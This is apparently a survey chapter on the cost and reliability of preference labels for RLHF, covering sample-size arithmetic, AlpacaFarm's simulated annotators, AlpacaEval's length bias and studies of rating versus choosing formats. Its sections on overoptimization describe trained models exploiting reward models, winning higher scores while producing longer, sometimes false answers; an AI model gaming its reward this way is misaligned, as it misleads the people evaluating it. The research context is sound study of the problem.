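The newest cost figures for preference data come from Banerjee and colleagues, in November 2026. AI-generated data cost them $0.010 per pair for helpfulness and $0.019 for summaries. That includes writing the prompts and both responses, but nearly all of the money was spent on the judge model, which voted 32 times on each pair.

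| Source | What was labelled | Human price | AI price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Preference between two summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| Li and colleagues | Preference pair, three human labels | ¥6.3 | ¥0.009 |
| Hakimi and colleagues | Hate speech in a short comment | $0.083 | $0.001 |
| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | Opinions in a text, three human labels | £0.41 | $0.0025 to $0.36 |
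| Banerjee and colleagues | Preference pair | $1.30 | $0.010 to $0.019 |

Banerjee and colleagues also trained three small open models on human or AI-made preference data bought with the same budget, and measured how often another AI model preferred the results to reference answers. For helpfulness, $100 bought 76 human pairs or about 9,800 AI-made ones. The AI-made data brought most of its improvement within a few hundred dollars and then stopped helping. Human data from HelpSteer3, a public Nvidia dataset, kept helping as the budget grew, and at $13,000 it overtook the best AI-made result for two of the three models. For summaries, human data never caught up, and splitting the budget between the two sources did not generally beat using the better one alone.

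These results favor AI feedback for a team with a small budget, but they don't isolate the value of a label. The models also learned to imitate the chosen responses, which differed between the human and AI data. Some of the human data used summaries from 2020, whereas a much newer model wrote the summaries in the AI data. The AI judge may also favor the same kinds of responses as the AI that labelled the data, although it agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. The researchers took the human labels from existing public datasets, so the experiment had no human labels on responses from the models being trained. A developer who signs a contract like the one Lambert describes is paying largely for this on-policy data.

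### How many judgments a comparison needs

Cost also limits how well anyone can check a result. Suppose a team has trained a new model and wants to know whether people prefer it to the old one. If people prefer it 52% of the time, a small study will probably miss the difference. The number of independent judgments needed is about

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\delta^2} = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{4 \times 0.02^2} = 4{,}900$$

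Here δ is the win rate's distance from 50%, the 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning the study would detect a real 52% win rate four times in five. With 500 judgments, it would do so only about one time in seven. Detecting a 51% win rate takes four times as many judgments, or 19,600, because δ is half as large.

| Who judges | Price per judgment | Cost of 4,900 |
|---|---|---|
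| Trained annotators, *Skywork-Reward-V2* | $0.10 to $0.70 | $490 to $3,430 |
| Crowdworkers, Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30 | $6,370 |
| Contractors at $50 an hour, two minutes each | $1.67 | $8,200 |
| Lawyers at $125 an hour, Yang and colleagues | $4 | $19,600 |
| Lawyers at $1,000 an hour, Yang and colleagues | $32 | $156,800 |

A large laboratory can easily afford most of these sums for a single comparison, but a university group, or anyone comparing ten versions of a model in a specialist field, often can't. At $0.01 each, 4,900 AI judgments would cost about $50, but thousands of judgments from one model give a very precise measure of that model's preferences rather than people's.

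The actual cost is usually higher because the formula counts only independent judgments with a clear winner. If annotators call 30% of pairs a tie, the team must buy 7,000 judgments to get 4,900 decisive ones. Several labels on the same pair also provide less information than the same number on different pairs. If two annotators agree 72% of the time, as in Stiennon et al., a team that collects three labels per pair needs about 9,200 labels to learn as much as it would from 4,900 pairs labeled once each.

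Even a well-funded study's result can fail to replicate. If two teams each collect 4,900 judgments and the true win rate is 52%, there is only a 64% chance that both will detect the difference. A team that has rebuilt someone else's model usually wants to show that the two are equally good, and failing to find a difference is not enough to show this. The team needs about 5,350 judgments to have 80% power to show that two equally good models are within two points of each other.

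In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Wilson Lee (2026) examined how often this problem arises in real comparisons. The main data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write their own prompts and choose between two models' answers. Of the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive judgments, 6 (17.6%) had win rates within ten points of 50%. The median distance from 50% among those six was 7.2 points, which takes about 506 judgments to detect with 90% power. The median pair in the whole sample had a win rate of 82% and needed only 26 judgments.

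Wilson Lee writes that most comparisons have small margins, which doesn't fit this count. But the count may understate how common small margins are, since pairs with a clear winner tended to attract more votes. On a similar site for code, 41% of comparisons were within ten points. Developers comparing successive versions of one model are also likely to see smaller differences than visitors comparing models from different companies.

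The paper recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate the margin before paying for a full study. In its example, a model wins 56% of 50 judgments, which implies that a full study needs about 731. But a pilot that small has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so it can rule out a very large difference between the models but little else. The true win rate could easily be 52%, in which case 731 judgments would be far too few.

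Choosing prompts carefully may reduce the number of judgments needed. Wilson Lee compared Arena with MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts. For model pairs that appeared in both, the win rate varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on MT-Bench. With 50 or 100 judgments, a study was also more likely to detect a difference between models on MT-Bench. Lee attributes this to larger margins on MT-Bench, but the paper's figures don't show larger margins. The median win rate was 78.5% on MT-Bench and 82% on Arena, and 3 of 15 MT-Bench pairs were within ten points of 50%, a slightly higher share than on Arena. The two samples contain different pairs of models, so these figures don't rule out a benefit from choosing prompts carefully.

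Less variation between prompts helps when annotators judge the same prompts repeatedly, as they do on a fixed benchmark, but the result may not hold for other prompts. It doesn't help by itself if every judgment uses a new prompt. In that case, a model that always wins on 52% of prompts and always loses on the rest is just as hard to tell from its rival as one that wins 52% of the time on every prompt.

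All these sums pay only for comparing finished models. To repeat the training as well, a second team would need the original labels or a new contract. Lambert notes that the standard terms often forbid buyers to release the labels. Many new teams avoid the expense by using AI feedback or another team's reward model.

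## AlpacaFarm and simulated annotators

In 2023, Dubois, Li and colleagues at Stanford University published *AlpacaFarm*, the first complete proposal for simulating annotators in RLHF research. To find out which training methods work best, they planned to test ideas on labels from language models and buy human labels only for the methods that did well.

The simulator has three parts. The first is a set of simulated annotators that label pairs of responses for training. The second is an automatic evaluation, in which the trained model answers 805 instructions from five public test sets and simulated annotators compare its answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model from 2022. The model's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins. The third is working code for several training methods, including PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT, and best-of-n,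 in which the model writes n responses and returns the one that the reward model scores highest.

All the methods started from LLaMA 7B, a small Meta model that the researchers had first trained on 10,000 example answers. They used another 10,000 instructions to produce pairs of answers for labelling. Dubois and colleagues say on the project's website that a full run costs under $200 and takes under 24 hours. Labels and one evaluation cost $70, and the rest was spent on renting computers.

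### Whose taste the human labels recorded

To test the simulator, the researchers also ran the process with people. They gave 34 Mechanical Turk crowdworkers a test of 25 comparisons and kept the 16 who matched the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time. The training labels cost $3,000, and evaluating each model cost another $242.

Five student authors made the answer key by labelling a shared set of pairs and picking 25 on which most of them agreed. A crowdworker had to match at least 18 of the 25 to pass. Someone clicking at random would pass about 2% of the time, so the test was good at catching people who weren't trying, but it was worse at telling careful people apart. Someone who agreed with the authors on 75% of such questions on average had a 73% chance of passing, and someone who agreed on 65% had a 31% chance.

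The test also selected for taste. The instructions told annotators to decide by their own preference, considering helpfulness, natural language and accuracy, but also their own aesthetics, such as which of two poems they liked better. A careful reader whose preferences differed from those of five Stanford students could therefore fail. The effect was probably modest, because questions on which most of those students agreed are likely to be clearer than average.

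The researchers also compared each annotator's choices with GPT-4's. One annotator agreed with GPT-4 only about 50% of the time, so they stopped working with that person and deleted the labels. Random clicking would produce the same figure, so the decision may well have been right. But the study was meant to measure how well models like GPT-4 agree with people, and the researchers had removed someone who disagreed with GPT-4. The human labels in the final validation came from 13 crowdworkers. With so few, keeping that person might have lowered the measured agreement between models and people by about a point. If the person was clicking at random, agreement among the people would have fallen too.

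### Thirteen prompts and a coin toss

Dubois and colleagues built 13 simulated annotators by writing different prompts for three OpenAI models. Five ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003. The prompts differed in their examples, their format and the number of comparisons they contained. In one prompt, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to prefer long responses, and in another, short ones. Each label comes from an annotator drawn at random. The program also shuffles the order of the two responses, because the models tended to favor the first, and samples the answer with some randomness, so the same prompt can give different choices. ChatGPT often replied that the choice depended on personal preference instead of making one. The researchers avoided this partly by making words such as "Neither" less likely.

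For training, the simulator then flips 25% of the labels. It does this by replacing half of them with coin tosses, which give the opposite label half the time. The coin tosses don't require a language model, so the paper puts the price of a thousand training labels at $6, compared with $12 for a thousand evaluation judgments and $300 for a thousand human labels.

If the pool prefers response A with probability $p$, the training labels prefer it with probability

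$$p' = 0.75p + 0.25(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.5p$$

Flipping 25% of the simulated labels at random turns a 90% preference into 70% and a unanimous one into 75%. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 75% preference corresponds to a gap of 1.1 between the two responses' scores. Smaller gaps call for a smaller penalty on moving away from the starting model. Consistent with this, AlpacaFarm used a penalty of 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. Someone who tuned the penalty in the simulator would have to tune it again for human labels.

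Before flipping, the pool agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, while a fourth person agreed with that majority 66% of the time. The comparison used about 650 pairs, so the margin of error is nearly four points and the two figures are statistically indistinguishable. After flipping, the pool's agreement would be about 57%.

Matching a person's 66% agreement rate is easier than it sounds. PyPI's *AlpacaEval*, the documentation for a successor project, reports that always picking the longer response agreed with the majority 62.2% of the time on essentially the same human labels. The pool of simulated annotators also tended to prefer longer responses, choosing them 64% of the time, compared with 62% for people. When only one response contained a list, people preferred it 69% of the time and the pool 63%.

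### Annotator variability and overoptimization

A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as well as the whole pool did and would have been simpler to use, but AlpacaFarm rejected it because it gave misleading results about overoptimization. The paper tested PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-n responses, and tracked the win rate as each method raised the reward model's score. With human labels and human judges, the win rate rose and then fell. The same happened with noisy simulated labels and the pool as judge. When GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the judgments, the win rate kept rising, which would have led a researcher to train for too long. Picking the best of 1,024 responses also looked much better than PPO, although people preferred PPO.

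Dubois and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was too consistent. They measured how often one label contradicts the majority of three others from the same source, and called this variance.

| Source of labels | Variance | Overoptimization |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% of labels flipped | 0.43 | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, no flips | 0.26 | No |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.1 | No |

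Label noise matters because a reward model has a limited number of labels to learn from. If two responses are close in quality, flipping a quarter of the labels halves the apparent difference between them, so 10,000 noisy labels carry about as much information as 2,500 clean ones. The reward model's scores then contain larger errors, so a search through 1,024 responses is more likely to end on one whose score is too high.

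In further tests, most of the overoptimization came from the flips. Without flips, the 13 annotators produced none, while a single GPT-4 prompt with flips seemed to produce some. The effect was strongest when the 13 annotators and the flips were combined. This is good evidence that random noise can cause overoptimization, but weak evidence about the effect of differences in taste between people. The human variance of 0.35 doesn't separate noise from taste either, because it comes from comparing different people's answers.

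The researchers chose a flip rate of 25% because it was the lowest they tried that produced overoptimization, so the simulator resembles people on this point partly because of tuning. The rate may also be too high. At 17.5%, which did not produce the effect, the pool's variance would rise from 0.26 to between 0.37 and 0.39, depending on how much disagreement varies from pair to pair. That is already above the human figure, yet people's labels did produce overoptimization. Something other than random noise probably contributed to overoptimization with human labels, though the different judges may also explain part of the gap.

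Human errors may not be spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) similarly found that, when classifying texts, language models disagreed with people mainly on texts that also divided people. Uniform flipping ignores this pattern and flips a quarter of the labels even when one response is plainly better. The method is still common, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes it as a standard protocol.

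Overoptimization also occurs without label noise. In earlier experiments, smaller reward models learned from noise-free labels supplied by a large reward model. They copied it imperfectly, and training against them still led to overoptimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with AlpacaFarm's data, with and without 25% of the labels flipped. Using the lowest score from five reward models prevented overoptimization in best-of-n in both conditions, but using the average score prevented it only without flips. All five models had learned from the same labels, so they probably shared some of the errors that the flips caused, which averaging can't remove.

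### A correlation of 0.98

The main evidence for AlpacaFarm is that it ranked models much as people did. The researchers trained and judged methods entirely in simulation, then repeated this for most of them with human labels. They also had simulated and human judges rate several existing models.

| Model | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
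| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Trained on 52,000 example answers | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Starting model (10,000 example answers) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3% | 6.5% |

The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.98. But almost any judge would rank GPT-4 first and LLaMA 7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, last. The correlation was 0.94 without the four models that the researchers had not trained themselves.

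That figure rests on six models, two of which had learned only from example answers, without any preference labels. The other four test the simulated training labels: PPO, best-of-1,024, expert iteration and binary FeedME, which fine-tunes a model on the chosen responses. People and the simulator ranked these four in the same order. Two random orderings of four items match one time in 24, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

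The simulator was less reliable at measuring how good each model was. Human judges preferred the PPO model to Davinci003, while simulated judges preferred Davinci003. The gain from PPO was similar, at 11 points with people and 10 in simulation.

A harder test is to train a model on simulated labels and then ask people to judge it. People preferred the model trained on the noisy simulated labels to Davinci003 43% of the time. The starting model had scored 44%, so people saw no improvement from training that simulated judges had credited with ten points. Training on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt gave 50%, and training on human labels gave 55%. (Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the difference between 50% and 55% is about two standard errors.)

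Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. Noisy labels make the simulator behave more like the human process, including its failures, but they train a worse model. They recommend the noisy pool for comparing methods and a single consistent annotator for training a model that people will use. This division is reasonable, but a gain in the simulator doesn't necessarily mean people would notice an improvement. The researchers tested only simple instructions with a single reply, and they started every method from the same small model.

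### From simulator to leaderboard

Training on preference labels made responses much longer. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, and after 40 steps of PPO on human labels they averaged 683. Some of the added text was false. Asked "Who made Berlin?", the starting model replied that the German people had. The model trained on human labels gave a short history in which Otto von Bismarck was the city's mayor. The model trained on simulated labels wrote that the Romans had conquered Berlin and renamed it "Berlinium".

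Length may also explain why human judges ranked the small PPO model above ChatGPT. The researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters so they would fit into the simulated annotators' prompts.

AlpacaFarm's evaluation soon became a separate project, AlpacaEval, with a public leaderboard of models. Its default judge was a single GPT-4 prompt, because an evaluator should give the same result each time. According to the project's PyPI page, the judge agreed with the human majority 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single person, and cost $13.60 per thousand judgments. A consistent judge can agree with the majority more often than a person does because one person's vote reflects personal tastes and mistakes that the majority doesn't share.

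The choice of judge made a large difference to the scores. The PPO model trained on AlpacaFarm's human labels won 41.2% of comparisons with Davinci003 when GPT-4 judged, 46.5% when Claude judged and 60.2% when ChatGPT judged. A team could therefore report that the model was clearly worse than Davinci003 or clearly better, depending on the judge. (These figures aren't directly comparable with the 55% from people, because AlpacaEval used longer Davinci003 answers.)

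AlpacaFarm did not correct for its simulated annotators' preference for longer answers, since people had a similar bias. This became a problem once developers competed for places on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked a version of GPT-4 to answer either as briefly as possible or in as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be brief and 64.3% when it was asked for detail.

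Their remedy was to fit a formula to the judge's past choices:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(q+\ell+d)}}$$

Here $q$ is the general difference in quality between the two models, $\ell$ depends on the difference in length between their answers, and $d$ accounts for some instructions being harder than others. Setting $\ell$ to zero estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. With this correction, GPT-4's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same two instructions, and the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction treats length as separate from quality, which is not always right.

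### Simulated people in 2026

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran a larger comparison between real and simulated people. They invited back 530 participants from the PRISM dataset, in 52 countries, and had each of them talk to four models side by side and rank them. They also had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographic details and own descriptions of their values and preferences. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking them.

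The simulated rankings again matched the human ones overall, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 between the models' estimated strengths. These correlations come from only four models, and in the version with real conversations, the simulation reversed the top two. The simulation was much worse at matching individual participants' judgments. GPT-4o picked the participant's favorite model 40% of the time after reading the real conversations and 32% of the time after holding its own conversations, when chance would give 25%. For comparison, Kirk and colleagues found that the participants' rankings and the scores they gave in the same session had the same favorite 69% of the time.

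An annotator can produce a good overall ranking from poor individual judgments, because errors across 1,855 sets of rankings largely cancel out as long as they don't favor a particular model. GPT-4o, for example, was biased toward whichever model came first. After holding its own conversations, it ranked the model in the first position best 45% of the time and the model in the last position best only 7% of the time. People ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. Because the researchers had randomized the order, GPT-4o's bias didn't favor any model in the overall ranking, but it made individual labels unreliable.

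In their conversations, simulated participants often chose general policy topics such as universal basic income, while only real people brought up abortion, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict or recent news. Simulated participants also flattered the models far more than people did. GPT-4o was already an old model by 2026, and Kirk and colleagues used a simple prompt, so a newer model or a better prompt may simulate people more accurately.

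Other recent work suggests that language models are still too uniform to imitate a group of people. *Beyond Consensus*, a 2026 survey of research on disagreement, concludes that the models' judgments understate how much people disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of items when labelling the safety of responses. It cites earlier findings that people disagree more.

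*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives researchers a formal way to decide whether a model can replace an annotator. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model matches the remaining people at least as well as that person does. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to datasets in which different people labelled different items. These tests suit a researcher who wants a good estimate of the majority view. They would not have revealed AlpacaFarm's problem with GPT-4, whose labels agreed with people's well enough but varied too little for the overoptimization experiment.

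### What another team can still rerun

Dubois and colleagues released their labels, trained models and code, but the simulated annotators ran on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of January 2024 for Davinci003, September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT named in the paper and March 2026 for the version of GPT-4. Another team can run the same 13 prompts on newer models, but those are different annotators that the team would have to check against people again. The simulated half of *PRISM-X* will soon have the same problem, since OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o on January 14, 2027.

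The human labels have lasted longer. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, from October 2026, still uses 648 of AlpacaFarm's pairs, with 2,596 human votes, to test evaluation methods. Researchers can also download the reward model that AlpacaFarm trained on its human labels, and some use it as a simulated annotator. It supplied the labels for Coste and colleagues' experiments. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used it to study repeated rounds of collecting new labels and retraining. Overoptimization shrank with each round but had not disappeared after four. Other teams can repeat these experiments with exactly the same annotator, though the reward model estimates what a small group of screened crowdworkers liked in 2023.

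## Changing the question and the instructions

People can label the same replies differently when researchers change only the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) measured this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They worked at the University of Birmingham with 33 graduate students on a computer science course, using 720 items from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, each a conversation with two possible replies.

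In one format, the students saw one reply at a time and rated its quality from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both replies and either picked the better one, saying whether it was a little or much better, or picked neither. The same two students labelled each item in both formats, at different times and with the items in a different order. A one-hour training session included examples of helpfulness, harmlessness and false statements, but the researchers left "quality" undefined so that the students would apply their own standards.

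To compare the formats, Dsouza and Kovatchev turned the ratings into choices. A student who gave reply A a 4 and reply B a 2 counted as preferring A, and equal ratings counted as no preference.

| Who is compared | Same answer | Opposite answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two students, both rating | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Two students, both choosing | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
| One student, rating and choosing | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |

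In the remaining cases, one answer was "no preference" and the other wasn't. The kappas count opposite answers as worse than these partial mismatches.

Developers usually collect choices rather than ratings, partly because they expect choices to be more reliable. These results offer little support for that expectation, since choosing produced identical answers slightly more often than rating did, but also opposite answers slightly more often.

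More surprisingly, when the format changed, a student repeated their own answer about as often as two different students gave the same answer in one format. Dsouza and Kovatchev make the stronger claim that answers match less well between formats than between people, which is true only after they remove the items that people disputed most. Removing those items raises agreement between people almost by definition.

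### Are some items simply ambiguous?

If a question is vague, or two replies are equally good, people should disagree about that item whichever format researchers use. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this by listing the disputed items in each format. The comparisons, like the ratings, used a five-point scale, from "A much better" to "B much better", and an item counted as disputed if the two students were at least three points apart. About 10% of the ratings and 13% of the comparisons were disputed.

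The two lists overlapped by 0.25, meaning that roughly a quarter of the items disputed in one format were also disputed in the other. Two unrelated lists of these sizes would overlap by about 0.11. The researchers concluded that very few items are ambiguous in every format, and that difficulty depends more on a study's design than on its items.

This matters to developers who clean their data by deleting disputed items. In the choosing format, deletion raised kappa from 0.40 to 0.64. A team that had collected ratings instead would also have reported cleaner data after deleting disputed items, but the items it deleted would have been mostly different.

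The result is good evidence against treating a disputed item as a bad item, but weaker evidence that ambiguous items don't exist, because two labels per item are too few to identify them. If half of the items were so unclear that students answered them at random in both formats, and nobody disagreed sharply over the other half, two students would be three or more points apart on 24% of the unclear items, or 12% of all items, which is close to what the researchers observed. Only 24% of those disputed items would be disputed again in the second format, because random answers don't always differ that much. A fixed set of ambiguous items could therefore produce an overlap of about 0.25. With ten or twenty labels per item, researchers could tell these explanations apart.

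The students also never repeated a format, so the study can't separate the effect of the question from ordinary inconsistency. Some of the answers that changed between rating and choosing would probably have changed anyway. The students were all on one course and had attended the same kind of training, so a more varied group might disagree more or about other things.

Collecting labels in both formats did not settle the disputes. When Dsouza and Kovatchev pooled all four labels for each item, overall agreement hardly changed. Krippendorff's alpha is a measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two labels per item. On the disputed items, it rose from −0.69 to −0.11, which is still no better than chance.

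### What rating and choosing do to a trained model

An earlier study, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), found a larger gap between the formats. It compared ratings on a seven-point scale with choices between the same responses. On 500 pairs labelled by people, the two formats gave the same result only 40.6% of the time. The paper describes this as disagreement on about 60% of comparisons, but most of these were ties in one format only. The formats favoured opposite responses in 14% of the pairs, close to the 12% in Birmingham.

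Some reversals seem to occur because annotators paid attention to different things. In one example, people who chose between two responses liked the denser one and found the other dull, but people who rated the responses separately marked the dense one down because they thought it hadn't followed the instructions. A side-by-side comparison may draw attention to how two responses differ, whereas someone who sees only one response has to compare it with the task.

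Ratings cost less than pairwise choices when each prompt has many responses. For example, five responses need five ratings but ten pairwise choices. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for GPT-3.5's ratings and $600 for its choices, partly because they asked it to compare each pair twice, once in each order.

They then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. People compared the selected responses with Davinci003's, again using both ratings and choices. The table gives the gain in win rate over Alpaca-7B without a reward model.

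| How people judged the results | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Rating | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favors the model trained in the same format, but their evidence is convincing only for choices. The choice-trained model did much better when people chose between responses. When people rated responses, the rating-trained model led by 0.7 points, which is far too small a difference to be meaningful with 553 test prompts. The experiment does suggest that a developer who trains and tests with choices may see a large advantage that disappears when people score each response separately. This matters because chatbot users normally see one response at a time.

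### Telling annotators to look for major errors

Researchers can also keep the format and change the instructions. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) did this at Meta when they built *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test for reward models that handle both images and text. They hired experts through the data company Surge AI at $250 an hour. For general questions about images, three experts judged whether each of two responses was correct and then which was better.

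In pilot rounds, some experts flagged points that nobody could settle, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the picture didn't show which. Others could reasonably have let this pass, so the researchers told annotators to look for major errors and ignore ambiguous or subjective ones. They also told them to count serious omissions, because a caption such as "this is a photo of a person" contains no mistake but is useless as a detailed description.

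After the revisions, all three experts agreed about correctness on 75% of responses, up from 61%. Because the answers were yes or no, exactly one of the three pairs agrees whenever the vote is split, so the agreement rate between two experts rose from 74% to 83%. Agreement on which response was better also rose, from 63% to 75% on the paper's measure.

It's not clear how much of this improvement came from better judgment. Annotators who overlook small errors will call more responses correct, which raises chance agreement. Three people who each independently call 85% of responses correct, without reading them, will be unanimous 62% of the time. If they call 91% correct, they will be unanimous 75% of the time. The published rates are not corrected for chance agreement. Yasunaga and colleagues also made several changes over a series of pilots, during which annotators may have become more practised.

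Even so, the researchers had good reason to narrow the instructions and discourage arguments over details such as puddles, because a test of reward models needs pairs with a clear winner. They also discarded comparisons on which all three experts gave different answers or most saw no difference. The resulting labels are useful for checking whether a reward model can detect serious errors, but they are little use for estimating how often people disagree.

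Another team could reuse the published instructions, but would have to correct them. They define a reasoning error as "fully addressing the question with accurate reasoning and a consistent final answer", which is the opposite of an error. The experts presumably understood what the researchers meant, but a language model given the same text might take the definition literally.

### Guidelines for AI annotators

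Higher agreement doesn't guarantee a better model. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on training by giving an AI annotator six different scoring prompts. The annotator, Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scored responses from 0 to 9. The researchers turned each set of scores into preference pairs and used DPO to train a smaller model on them, keeping the training prompts and the number of pairs the same each time.

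In the simplest version, the annotator scored one response at a time without guidelines. In the other five, it was given two responses together. Some of these versions added a general scoring guide, some required an explanation first, and the most detailed one had the annotator answer a checklist of questions about the task at hand. The researchers repeated the experiment with another annotator, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and with another set of prompts, UltraFeedback. The table shows the trained models' average scores on five benchmarks. The model scored 34.03 before this training.

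| What the AI annotator saw | Main test | Qwen as annotator | UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response, no guidelines | 43.45 | 43.42 | 42.66 |
| Two responses, no guidelines | 41.47 | 41.27 | 41.34 |
| Two responses, scoring guide | 41.30 | 41.79 | 41.35 |
| Two responses, explanation | 41.75 | 41.90 | 40.74 |
| Two responses, scoring guide and explanation | 41.23 | 41.04 | 41.93 |
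| Two responses, checklist and explanation | 40.33 | 40.81 | 40.51 |

(Three of the averages printed in the paper don't match its benchmark scores, so the table gives recalculated values for these.)

The simplest prompt did best all three times. In the main test, it scored 1.98 points higher than the plain two-response prompt and 3.12 points higher than the checklist. It did best both on benchmarks that score responses separately and on one that compares them in pairs, so a match between the training and evaluation formats doesn't explain the result.

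He and colleagues argue that simple prompts let annotators use their own judgment, while detailed protocols add noise. Their data support this more clearly for the format than for the guidelines. They never gave guidelines to an annotator that scored one response at a time, so most of the winning prompt's lead reflects the change from two responses to one. Among the two-response prompts, the scoring guide lowered the average by 0.17 points in the main test, raised it by 0.52 with Qwen, and made almost no difference on the UltraFeedback prompts.

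The guide also gave very little detail. It defined a score of 8 or 9 as an "exceptional response that excels in all aspects", without explaining what those aspects were. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, by contrast, told people what to do when helpfulness and truthfulness conflicted.

The checklist contained real guidance, and it came last in every test. But an 8-billion-parameter model, much smaller than the annotator, wrote the questions from the user's prompt. One question for a summary was whether the bullet points were "concise and easy to understand". The annotator had to base its score partly on how many questions it answered with "yes", so a response could lose points for missing something trivial. The questions could also miss a serious flaw. The experiment shows that a mediocre checklist can harm a model, but one written by an expert might not.

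### A controlled test with people

None of these studies isolates the effect of instructions on human annotators, which requires assigning people to different instructions at random. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, but their participants judged routes through a simple computer game instead of text.

Participants learned to steer a delivery vehicle around a grid. They lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the destination. They then compared pairs of short routes. Everyone learned the same scoring rules, so the researchers could change the question while keeping the goal the same.

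Even with a shared goal, people can reasonably disagree about which of two routes is better. Suppose one picks up a coin but leads away from the destination, while the other heads straight for the destination but stops before arriving. The first has earned more points so far, and the second shows better decisions. RLHF algorithms have to be designed around one of these criteria, and they learn the wrong goal if people use the other.

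One experiment changed only the wording of the question. A control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", a second group was asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and a third was asked which path reflected better decision-making. Asking about immediate outcomes had a small but statistically significant effect, shifting people's choices toward the path with more points so far. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people already tended to judge paths that way. Both rewordings generally helped an algorithm learn the game's real goal when the algorithm assumed the matching criterion.

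Each group in that experiment had only nine people, and the significance tests compared individual labels, so a couple of unusual participants could account for much of the difference. A larger experiment, with about 40 people per group, gives stronger evidence. The researchers showed one group each route's points so far and another group a measure of each route's decision quality, without telling anyone to use the numbers. In both groups, choices clearly shifted toward agreement with the number shown.

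The experiments also show how instructions can go wrong. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to make people consider where a route would probably lead instead produced a significant shift toward judging the quality of decisions. In another experiment, the researchers taught ten people to calculate points so far and choose accordingly. These people's labels fitted the intended criterion much better than the control group's, but the algorithm learned a worse version of the goal from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the criterion itself, because choices based only on points so far may not contain enough information to recover the goal.

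There is less direct evidence for text. The closest comparison is in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, where labels from the same annotators improved a reward model by 0.4 points when the annotators worked without guidance and by 1.1 points when they had guidelines and other background information. In 2026, Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* still listed the effect of instructions on annotators' judgments among the questions researchers needed to test.

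### Whose preferences should the labels record?

Detailed instructions make labels easier to reproduce, but they can replace the annotators' preferences with those of the person who wrote the instructions. Suppose a bank is training an assistant, and 60% of people prefer replies that include a joke. If annotators follow their own taste, two of them will agree 52% of the time, and a reward model will score the joking reply 0.4 points higher. If the bank tells annotators to reject jokes and they comply 95% of the time, agreement rises to about 90%, and the reward model scores the plain reply 2.9 points higher. Another team could easily reproduce these labels with the same instructions, but the labels would no longer show that most people prefer the jokes.

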